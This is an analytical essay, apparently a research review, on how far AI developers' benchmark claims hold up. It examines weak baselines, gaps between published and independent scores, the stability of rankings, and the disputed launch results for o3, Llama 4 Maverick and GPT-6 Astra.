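The two teams' results for Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR agree closely. Despite its high reported score, Open-RS3 shows almost no gain over the model it started from, while DeepScaleR still scores at least 8 points above its own starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged DeepScaleR the only model in the group with robust gains across tests.

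The result for STILL-3 is less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that it was not significantly better than its starting model, but its 6-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times the standard error from the ten runs. So the lead is probably real on those 30 problems. It is much less certain on new problems, and STILL-3 led by only 1.7 points on AIME'25, the following year's competition.

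Re-testing sometimes raises a score. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6% on AIME'24 for DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose developers had reported 50.0%. A small model from Nvidia scored 85.7% on AMC'23, against a reported 79.3%. Tu and colleagues warn that some of the differences arise because the original papers averaged attempts differently. They still consider this kind of training effective on mathematics and code.

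Gains from reinforcement learning held up better on base models than on DeepSeek's model, which had already learned to reason from a stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 64.6% to 77.9% with SimpleRL-Zoo's training and to 83.9% with Open Reasoner Zero's. Most of the trained models still did no better than Alibaba's instruct versions. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception and beat the instruct version on five of the six tests.

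Gains on older tests also shrank on newer ones. Oat-Zero-7B was 7.3 points ahead of its base model on AIME'24 but only 0.1 ahead on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such drops as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the methods worked better on the tests their developers had been tracking than on others. By contrast, models trained on stronger models' worked solutions kept most of their advantage on AIME'25.

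### When the disputed effects hold

Random rewards might still help somewhat even if the baselines in *Spurious Rewards* were too low. In *Mirage or Method?*, accepted for ICLR 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when such rewards help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct, random and wrong rewards, on mathematics and on logic puzzles.

Correct rewards helped in almost every case. Random and wrong rewards helped mainly when the model was already good at the task, which Wu and colleagues measure by how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. On MATH500, random rewards raised Qwen's score from 40.8% to 57.5% but lowered Llama's from 32.5% to 26.8%. On a set of difficult logic puzzles, correct rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while rewarding wrong answers left it at zero.

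*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes the surprising results to contamination, meaning that Qwen models had seen the test problems in training. In a check by Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw only the first 80% of each MATH500 problem and still answered 58% of them correctly. A Llama model answered only 2.8% correctly on the same MATH500 test. Qwen answered none of the AIME'25 problems correctly when they were also cut short, but this is weak evidence of contamination because those problems are much harder.

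Contamination can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues found no sign of it in one set of puzzles about made-up arithmetic operations, but random rewards still raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%.

However, *Mirage or Method?* also reports a low baseline for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Its 40.8% is almost 24 points below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The models trained on random or wrong rewards scored about 57%, which is lower than the untrained model's score in the standard set-up. Correct rewards raised the score to 71.0%. Without an answer key, rewarding the model's most common answer raised it to 69.4%, and making the model more confident raised it to 70.8%. On AMC'23, the two baselines are close (31.0% and 30.0%), and random rewards still raised the score to 45.7%, but the test has only 40 problems, so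 the gain is about six answers.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original papers made. Uninformative rewards can raise the scores of some models on tasks they can already do, but on MATH500 a better prompt or parser may raise them just as much.

### Weak baselines in other fields

Weak baselines were a problem before language models. In recommendation systems, for example, earlier researchers were able to reproduce the results of seven neural methods and found that simpler methods could often beat six of them. The largest count comes from physics, where McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the differential equations that describe fluids. These papers usually aim to find an approximate solution faster than a standard numerical solver.

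McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare speed at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed. Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1%, and a neural network takes one second to reach an error of 5%. It would be true to claim that the network is 100 times faster. But if the standard solver can reach a 5% error in half a second on a coarser grid, it is twice as fast as the network at that accuracy. The second rule is to compare with an efficient solver for the equation being solved.

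They found 82 papers that made such a comparison. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning won, four that it lost, and two reported similar or mixed results. The table in their paper sorts the 76 winners as follows:

| Verdict on the baseline | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 79% |
| Possibly weak | 2 | 3% |
| Fair | 14 | 18% |

Of the 60 papers with weak baselines, 25 used an inefficient solver. The other 35 broke only the first rule, so a fairer comparison might have required only running the same solver at a lower resolution. The 60 papers may have accurately measured the wrong baselines, so Stoltz and colleagues' description of the baselines as "underreported" is misleading.

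These verdicts rest on the judgement of two specialists, although they gave a paper the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. Stronger evidence comes from ten papers whose results they reproduced with better baselines. The standard solver beat the machine learning method in seven of them. Machine learning still won in the other three, so a method can be useful even if its authors chose a weak baseline. Seven out of ten may not be typical of the field, because the ten were mostly highly cited papers on simpler equations, where good solvers are easiest to find.

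Building a strong baseline for every paper takes expertise that reviewers often lack. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could build the baselines instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. Each study had introduced a deep learning method (one based on large neural networks). For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data but not the test answers, and had to write a program that made predictions. The program could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained models.

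They measured each baseline's strength as

strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (deep learning score − trivial score),

where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the most common outcome. If the trivial rule scores 50%, the deep learning model 90% and the baseline 88%, the strength is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%. The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. In 12 of the 36, the baseline matched or beat the published deep learning model.

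Claude made five attempts at each task, and 23 of the 180 attempts produced no usable predictions. Ellington and colleagues left those out and used the median of the rest. Counting the failures as zero lowers the mean strength from 85.7% to 79.6% but does not change the median.

The baselines were not always simple. The instructions asked only for a reasonable baseline, and 47 of the 157 successful programs used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Some of the 12 results may therefore show only that a different neural network would have done as well, not that the task could be done without one. The task documents also usually stated the published score, so Claude often knew what it had to beat. Claude doesn't seem to have recalled the answers from its own training, because in a separate test on nine tasks the median strength fell to 17% when it received no training data.

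The 12 studies may also have had aims beyond a high score on one task, such as building a model that works on many kinds of data. The team could not always reconstruct a task exactly, so a narrow win for the baseline could come from a difference in the data. Still, when a baseline matches the published model, there is good reason to ask the authors what their method adds. Authors could use a tool like this to answer that question before they publish.

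## Developers' published scores compared with outside measurements

A weak baseline makes a new model look good without changing the model's own score. Outsiders can check that score too, by running the developer's model on the same test. Each matched pair of results gives a gap:

gap = developer's score − outsider's score.

A positive gap may be due to inflation, which can happen if the developer runs the test several times and publishes the best result. It may also be due to chance, or to differences in the prompts, token limits or scaffolds the two sides used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that scores on three mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies, which asks only for an explanation, an exact answer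 and a confidence score. An outside tester who left out the prompt could easily have mistaken the resulting gap for inflation.

### Eight models on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI compared published and independent scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model that it had tested itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error | *p*-value |
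|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

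For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the published and outside scores by the gap's standard error, then calculated how often chance would produce a result at least that far from zero. No gap was statistically significant. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had used majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and only the most common answer counts. It concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

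The test could have detected only large exaggerations. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap had to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Each of the eight developers could have added 3 points to an accurate score without failing the test.

The standard errors also look too large for judging the gaps between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's. For a model that gets 73.2% of 198 questions right, the usual formula gives an uncertainty of 3.1 points from the choice of questions, almost the same as the 3.2 listed for Claude Opus 4.1. But that uncertainty mostly cancels in the gap between two scores, because the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions. If the listed errors were right for the gaps, about a third of the gaps should have been larger than one standard error, but none was.

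Six of the seven GPQA scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. Mistral is excluded because it did not publish a score of its own, and Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Chance could explain these gaps. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six of seven would be positive one time in 16. Based on Epoch AI's standard errors, the average gap has a standard error of about 1.0 points, so it is not statistically significant either.

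A calculation that ignores those errors and uses only the spread of the seven gaps gives a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1 points, which may indicate a small bias. Seven models are too few to confirm this, and better settings could produce a 1-point gap as easily as inflation could. Still, the comparison is good evidence against large, widespread inflation on this test.

Choosing one model per developer also left out at least one large mismatch. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs. If the 3 points are a standard error, this gap would have failed the test by a wide margin. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

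An outsider's score isn't the true score either. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks why two Gemini models run in OpenAI's simple-evals harness scored 3 to 4 points below Google's figures. One of Google's figures was 86.4%, the same as the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table, where Epoch AI's result is only 1.6 points lower. One forum post is weak evidence, but two outsiders can plausibly differ from each other by as much as either differs from the developer.

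GPQA-Diamond scores are unusually easy to reproduce because the test needs no judge or scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, which needs a scaffold, Brand and Denain's score for DeepSeek R1-0528 was almost 25 points below DeepSeek's own.

### A larger collection of pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), compares 194 matched pairs of developers' and outsiders' scores from 15 benchmarks. Developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

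The independent scores came from Artificial Analysis and from outside evaluations in Epoch AI's database. Most of the developers' scores came from LLM Stats, a website that lists 221 self-reported GPQA results and no verified ones. Because these sources use different names for the same model, Donahue had a language model match them. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes the steps:

1. The language model groups the different names of each developer, such as "Google" and "Google DeepMind".
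2. Within each developer, it groups the names that seem to refer to one model and gives each match a confidence score from 0 to 1.
3. If the confidence is below 0.85, it repeats the match three times. The match stands if all three attempts agree. Otherwise it goes to a person or is dropped.
4. The same process matches the names of benchmarks and separates different versions, such as AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.
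5. A last check asks whether the two sides used the same prompts, scoring and tools. When the sources don't record these details, a language model decides.

The final check is the weakest because a language model can't determine whether an outsider used the same settings as the developer if the developer didn't publish them. The 5-point average therefore probably includes many differences in set-up. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method. The serious ones include a bias towards reasoning versions of models, rough conversions between scoring scales and arbitrary limits for excluding outliers.

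A few wrong matches could have a large effect on the average gap. Suppose that in 20 of the 194 pairs, the developer tested a model's reasoning version and the outside evaluator tested its ordinary version, which scores 20 points lower. Those mismatches would add about 2 points to that gap.

The gaps also vary widely. If the confidence interval treats the pairs as independent, its width implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The distribution has a long tail of large positive gaps, so a typical gap may be smaller than 5 points. The method page's example is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA-Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. Donahue's pages also give different *p*-values for the difference between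 American and Chinese developers, 0.29 on the main page and 0.13 in *About This Project* (2026).

The SPAR result is therefore reasonable evidence that published scores tend to be higher than independent ones, but poor evidence of how much developers exaggerate. It does not conflict with Epoch AI's result, because most of the 15 benchmarks are not GPQA-Diamond.

A 5-point excess in developers' published scores, if real, would distort only some leaderboard claims. A developer's lead is unchanged if it copies the rival's score from the rival's own report and both scores are 5 points too high. If the rival's score comes from an independent leaderboard, the lead grows by 5 points, because only the developer's own score is too high. Google's Terminal-Bench row for Gemini 3.5 Flash combined sources in this way, but the scores shared a scaffold, which removed one likely cause of a gap between developers'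 scores and independent ones.

### Government re-tests

As part of its own evaluations, CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It later reproduced the developer's published GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 results for GLM-5.2. Both times, it downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers it controlled, using the developer's recommended settings.

These matches show that another team can reproduce the scores under the developer's conditions. They are weaker evidence that the developers had no advantage, because CAISI ran the tests to rule out mistakes in its own set-up. An evaluator who gets a lower score than expected is likely to look for a fault and correct it, and may stop looking once the scores agree. In a fairer test of the developer, the evaluator would choose the settings before comparing the results and keep them unchanged.

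Agent tests are harder to run under matching conditions. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. A developer's higher score on that benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of inflation.

CAISI's results also show that a developer can publish accurate scores and still give too favourable a picture. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sets contain different benchmarks, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. V4 Pro was only a point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond (90% against 91%), but it was 16 points behind (44% against 60%) on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites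 software in another programming language. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad.

CAISI compared its GLM-5.2 results with two claims by Z.ai. Z.ai said GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and that its capability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. The table gives CAISI's scores with their standard errors.

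| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |

CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but it counted cybersecurity tasks as coding. On the two software tests alone, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored too close to separate. CAISI's results gave less support to Z.ai's comparison with Claude. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified and 19 on PortBench, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai's claim might still hold in another scaffold, since CAISI ran every model in the same generic one. Anyone who checked only GPQA-Diamond would have found Z.ai's score accurate and the three models level.

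### Whether the order survives when the scores do not

A leaderboard claim can be right about the order of the models even if the scores are wrong. The best-known evidence for this comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of two popular tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They collected new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the relationship was close to

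new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Two models that scored 80% and 75% on the old test would score about 68.6% and 63.1% on the new one. Both scores fall by more than 11 points, but the lead grows from 5 points to about 5.5. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and that years of tuning on the old tests explains little of the drop.

Even there, the model that ranked first on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model that had been fourth, only 0.4 points behind, came first. Recht and colleagues also had to rebuild one older method, and their version scored 17% below its published result on the original test. They warned readers not to treat it as an exact reproduction. A developer that rebuilds a rival's method can understate that method's score by as much without noticing.

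The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings carry over to other datasets and accuracy figures don't. For example, researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

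Hardt thinks rankings of language models are less reliable because developers train them on different and often secret data. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI systems tests designed for people, also accepts that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt say it isn't cheating to train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses without showing it the test questions. But a worse model can then beat a better one that had less of this training.

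Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same examples for each benchmark. The average agreement between rankings on different benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. On average, the order of 24% of model pairs differed between two benchmarks before the training, and 12% after it.

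The remedy has limited use for launch tables because it requires training access to every model and measures how each could perform after further training, rather than as customers receive it. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion weights, far fewer than most leading models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks the result can depend heavily on which training examples the evaluator picks.

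These experiments test whether a ranking on one benchmark predicts the ranking on another. In most launch tables, developers make a narrower claim, about how models rank on one named benchmark. For that claim, Epoch AI's comparison is more encouraging than its significance tests suggest. The eight models rank in the same order by their published scores as by Epoch AI's, even though the published scores came from different harnesses. Luck probably helped, since GPT-5 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.7 points in the published scores and 0.3 in Epoch AI's.

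Rankings also hold up fairly well when evaluators use new tasks but keep the rest of the set-up the same. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the rankings of 25 entries on public and held-out tasks had a tau of 0.87, so about 20 of the 300 pairs changed order. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests engineering work, compares scores on cases that models could use during development with scores on hidden cases. Thirteen models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the development cases, and a fourteenth, Argon, scored 35 points higher. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, but three models within a point of each other on the hidden cases changed places. Changing the judge can have a similar effect. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges ranked the runs almost identically but differed in how high they scored them.

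*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models by how often they respond unsafely, using several benchmarks and scoring methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but the ranks of seven models in between had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places.

A difference in harness can be a bigger problem, because it may lower some models' scores and not others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its authors' results with those of Stanford's HELM. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on four others, where software looked for an exact label in the model's free text. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the authors' did not. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so neither figure is precise.

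Whether a published lead survives therefore depends on how much the gap between developers' and outsiders' scores varies from model to model. If the gaps are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, then

chance that the order reverses = chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *d* ÷ (1.41 × *s*),

where *d* is the published lead. The seven self-reported GPQA-Diamond scores in Epoch AI's table give an *s* of about 1 point, so an outsider would reverse a 2-point lead about 8% of the time. With the 11-point spread implied by SPAR's data, the figure would be 45%, barely better than a coin toss. That is too pessimistic, because wrong matches widen the spread, and so do differences between benchmarks that affect both models equally. If *s* were 5 points, a 2-point lead would still reverse 39% of the time, and the lead would have to be about 10 points to be as safe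 as a 2-point lead on GPQA-Diamond.

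## Case reports of disputed launch comparisons

Comparing many models at once can show how often developers' scores hold up, but seldom why a particular score did not. Three disputed launches produced enough documents to look for the cause: OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In each case, much of the argument was about which system had produced the score, and whether customers could use that system or whether rivals had been tested the same way.

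### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, it announced a score on FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard problems that mathematicians had written for Epoch AI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to *Nobody's Perfect*, an article on Techstrong.ai. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. The next-best model had scored 2%.

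OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI published its own result, about 10%, on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

On its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more compute, and it used different questions (180 problems from November 2024 instead of 290 from February 2025). Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not say how much each difference contributed.

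The change of questions probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 right answers. If all 180 problems were among the later 290, those 45 answers alone would give o3 15.5% on the larger set.

There is better evidence that the model had changed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested both the preview and the public version. OpenAI confirmed to it that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products and running with less compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives these scores on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-1:

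| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | High compute | 88% |
| Public, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Public, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |

One organisation ran both versions, so a difference between testers is unlikely to explain the drop. But the table may exaggerate the loss of ability. OpenAI said the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that it had not directly trained the public model on the puzzles.

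At its "high" setting, the public o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers. It also found that earlier answers were more often correct than later ones, so the 82% was probably too high. A tester who published that figure could have seemed to confirm the preview's score.

OpenAI's announcement may have contained a reproducible figure. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't Over-Update on FrontierMath Results*, FrontierMath's main developer, Elliot Glazer, points out that the announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The lower score agrees with Epoch AI's later measurement. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in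 Epoch AI's. Glazer, who had seen the reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run, described it as extremely long.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, responded that the company had made the public o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Those are sensible product changes, but they mean that the 25% score described a system that OpenAI's customers did not receive.

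OpenAI's models still led their rivals in Epoch AI's results, where o4-mini came first with between 15% and 19%, followed by o3-mini and o3, and models from xAI and Anthropic scored lower. The size of the lead did not reproduce. The announcement had compared o3's score at an unusually high level of compute with the scores of under 2% that Epoch AI gave for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

Many people also distrusted the result because, as Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day it unveiled o3. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI states that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Access to the solutions isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them. It also does little to explain the gap, because OpenAI had the same access when it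 built the public o3.

Both scores also came from a flawed set of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Those errors would change the gap between the scores only if they affected the 180 problems and the 290 differently, but they make both scores doubtful measures of o3's mathematical ability.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

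Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick as a model that anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised the model's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena is the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena.

The experimental Llama 4 model on LMArena was different from the one people could download. On 8 April 2025, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

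LMArena then tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Visitors to the site judged both versions in the same kind of test, so the customisation is the most likely cause of the difference.

Meta answered that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its title, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name Meta submitted included the word "Experimental". Meta also said in its announcement that an experimental version had earned the 1417, but it did not tell readers that the score did not apply to the free download, so they could still assume that the download would do about as well.

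Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. His position gives the remark some weight, but the remark doesn't identify which results he meant or what Meta did to them.

### How much private testing can add

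Meta had also tried many versions of its model before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random contests from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and traced 27 unnamed models to Meta and 10 to Google. LMArena did not require companies to publish the scores of such models, so a company could test several and release the one that did best. The abstract of the paper's conference version describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before one model appeared publicly in second place.

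Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected to this evidence in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since the intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, and two such scores will often differ by 17. But a company can exploit noise if it can choose which score to publish. By the formula given earlier for choosing the best of several set-ups, publishing the better score of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of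 27 would add about 22.

More votes reduce the gain. LMArena calculated an advantage of about 11 points for a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, less than half the standard error in the experiment with the identical copies. LMArena's estimate and the 22 points above are compatible because they are based on different amounts of noise.

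The paper's larger estimates are less reliable. Its summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Under the same formula, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points in the variants' scores, and the second about 27. This difference supports LMArena's objection that the researchers picked the spread arbitrarily and that it determined the answer.

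LMArena also said that any bias disappears as new votes arrive after the launch. The bias disappears only gradually if the old votes still count. If a variant wins the private contest with 2,000 votes and a score 12 points too high, its combined score will still be about 6 points too high after another 2,000 votes from new users. For developers that had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

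The 38-point difference between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B is larger than chance would usually produce, so the higher-scoring one probably did suit the site's users better. LMArena reasonably says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the published table is still unfair if one company has entered the best of 27 variants and another has entered the only model it tried.

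The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that LMArena had told only some companies about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit models if there was capacity. It also said it had helped Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, test nine models before release. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and the authors disclosed that interest.

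Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score and limit each company to a stated number of private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena first replied that it published only the scores of models that companies released. Willison objected that a company could still choose its highest-scoring variant and keep the others' scores secret. The reply was also hard to reconcile with the Maverick episode a few weeks earlier, when the published score belonged to a version that Meta had not released.

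### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced that the model had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and goals by playing, and it scores better if it needs fewer moves. A table on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists this score beside 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

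Nobody disputes the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
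| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. A game takes many API requests, and before each move a reasoning model may produce long reasoning that the user doesn't see. In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. If it works out that a lever opens a door only after two other moves, but leaves this out of its notes, it may have to discover the rule again.

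The adapter preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next, so Astra can continue it. It also uses compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so the model can keep going. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, so those scores may be less precise than their decimal places suggest.

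OpenAI has a good case for calling the adapter the fairer test of its product. It explains in a footnote that the harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's documented API, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. A company that builds an agent on Astra would have little reason to discard the model's reasoning after each move. Customers could buy the system that earned the score, which is an important difference from o3 and Maverick.

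The comparison with Sol is harder to defend. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the table compared a new model that had the extra memory with an old one that did not. TNW, which had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, later gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. This cuts Astra's lead from 92.1 points to 54.9, which is still a large improvement that OpenAI could have reported without a caveat about the harness.

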